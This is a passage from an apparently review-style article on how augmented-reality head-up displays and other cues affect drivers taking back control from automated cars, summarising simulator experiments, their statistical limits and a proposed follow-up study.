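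The takeover disturbed people's driving for up to 30 seconds. Drivers pressed the brake pedal more abruptly and produced higher accelerations than when driving manually throughout. Both effects were smaller with the augmented-reality HUD than with the classical one. Drivers using the augmented-reality HUD also changed lane further before the last possible point. Langlois and Soualmi infer that these drivers were more aware of the situation, but say they still needed to analyse eye movements to confirm it.

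Kim and colleagues report that the augmented-reality version used arrows to show drivers which direction to take, and that the time of the first response did not differ significantly between the displays. If guidance mainly helps after the driver has looked up, we would expect smoother braking but no earlier response.

A 2022 simulator experiment with 36 people fits less neatly. It compared two augmented-reality designs, a pointing arrow and a more eye-catching "virtual shadow", with an interface that had no augmented reality. That baseline could mean an ordinary HUD or no HUD, and nothing identifies it as a head-down request with the same information. The measures were takeover time and eye movements, and the benefit depended on the hazard:

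| Hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | Both augmented-reality designs better than the baseline |
| Cyclist or similar road user swerves into the lane; vehicle ahead makes a U-turn; pedestrian crosses | Virtual shadow best |
| Vehicle overtakes from behind; cyclist or similar road user runs a red light | No significant difference |

Drivers with either augmented-reality design also looked away from the road less often. If the gains were in takeover time, this experiment disagrees with the review by Kim and colleagues, possibly because the experiment's hazards were sudden. When a pedestrian steps out, the driver must find the pedestrian before responding sensibly, so a marker that speeds up the search may also speed up the response. A broken-down vehicle straight ahead requires no search. However, drivers would also need to find a red-light runner, and the graphics brought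 no significant gain in that case.

### Takeovers with time to spare

All the experiments so far gave drivers 12 seconds or less. Rodrigues's master's thesis at the University of Madeira, *Rebuilding Driver Situation Awareness through the use of Augmented Reality* (2024), covers a takeover that a navigation system can foresee. Drivers in a virtual-reality simulation of the island's main motorway watched a video on a tablet while the car drove itself. Thirty seconds before the planned exit, a sound and a visual request told them to take over. They had to move from the left lane to the right lane and then leave the motorway.

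Each of the 12 drivers analysed used three systems:

- The dashboard system flashed a takeover symbol head-down, with the route on the centre console.
- The HUD system flashed the same symbol with a short message in the forward view. The driver could also swipe through three panels of advice on the console.
- The augmented-reality system put the request on the driver's tablet, warnings on the mirrors, a coloured outline around the nearest car in the right lane, and moving arrows at the exit. The colour of the outline showed how safe it was to move over.

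The dashboard system is a head-down baseline, but the other two systems each added information to it. Drivers using the HUD system also needed a free hand for the console panels, which Rodrigues thinks is why they took slightly longer to put both hands on the wheel.

Drivers took over after about 10 seconds on average, and takeover time did not differ significantly between the systems (p = 0.39). With augmented reality they moved to the right lane later, 22 seconds after the request, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.15). Lane position did differ significantly when Rodrigues averaged it over the first 25 or 30 seconds, but only because drivers with augmented reality changed lanes later.

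Rodrigues suggests that drivers changed lanes late because they were using the outline to make sure that the lane was safe. They had 30 seconds, so waiting did no harm, and a careful driver would do the same. But they might also have been waiting for the colour to change, or working through more graphics than they needed. The gaze data slightly support the first explanation, because drivers looked more often at the right-hand mirror and window with augmented reality, and that is where they should look before moving right. Some of the graphics were in the mirror, so guidance placed at the sides can draw a driver's eyes there.

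With only twelve drivers, the absence of significant differences means little. Even a well-chosen test would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The tests here were weaker, since the published p values match an analysis that treats the 36 drives as coming from 36 different people. Rodrigues concludes that the new systems did not harm takeover quality, but the data can't establish that. Questionnaires on workload and awareness also showed no significant differences.

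### Guidance without a HUD

If the gains come from the content of the guidance, they should also appear when drivers receive it without a head-up display, and in several studies they do. Kim and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which drivers steered sooner when lights in the car indicated the direction of the lane change. In a 2019 experiment, vibration on one side of the seat made drivers steer sooner and more often in the correct direction. In a 2015 experiment, the seat vibrated to show where other vehicles were approaching from, and drivers changed lane sooner and checked their mirrors more. In the experiment with the stereoscopic dashboard, drivers chose a safe lane more often when the instrument cluster showed a picture of the traffic than when it showed a plain icon.

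Some of these signals sped up the first steering response, which augmented reality mostly does not. This is probably because drivers can take in the signals without looking at them, as with the light strips that Shi and colleagues tested. A green lane on the windscreen can't help until the driver looks up, and by then the driver's hands are already moving to the wheel.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

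More recent experiments have not settled whether guidance works better on a head-up display than on a head-down one. Gomaa and colleagues (2025) used both types of display, but they tested only simple icons, and drivers probably faced different hazards with each display. Song and Liu (2026) compared a tablet, a head-up display and an augmented-reality head-up display, but their participants drove manually.

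*From awareness to intent* (2026) kept the display's position constant and varied its content. In the study, 48 people used an augmented-reality HUD that could show what the car had detected, what it planned to do, or both. They drove by day and by night, with visible and hidden hazards. The extra information improved takeovers by improving drivers' awareness of the situation. Cues about what the car had detected helped awareness most, while cues about its plans did more to help drivers trust it to the right degree. The paper presents these cues as a way to prepare drivers for failures that come without a takeover request.

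*Task-Based AR-HUD in Autonomous Driving* compares three augmented-reality designs, one of which asked the driver to approve the car's planned manoeuvres. That version gave drivers a stronger sense of control and drew their attention back to the road. The study mostly collected ratings of control, comfort and emotion, so it is at best indirect evidence about takeovers.

The missing comparison would be easy to add to Greatbatch and colleagues' experiment, because the bird's-eye picture they showed on a HUD could be shown unchanged on an instrument panel. Lanes coloured on the road itself have no exact head-down equivalent, because their alignment with the road is part of the information they give the driver.

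The size of such an experiment would depend on what it measures. Suppose the HUD's advantage over the panel in takeover time were 0.14 seconds larger for informative requests than for generic ones. Detecting this would take about 390 drivers, if each made one takeover with each of the four versions and the difference between two takeover times had a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds, as assumed earlier. The time to complete the lane change is a more promising measure, since guidance shortened it by 1.4 seconds in the experiment by Eriksson and colleagues. If the display's position accounts for even a third of that gain, a much smaller experiment could detect it.
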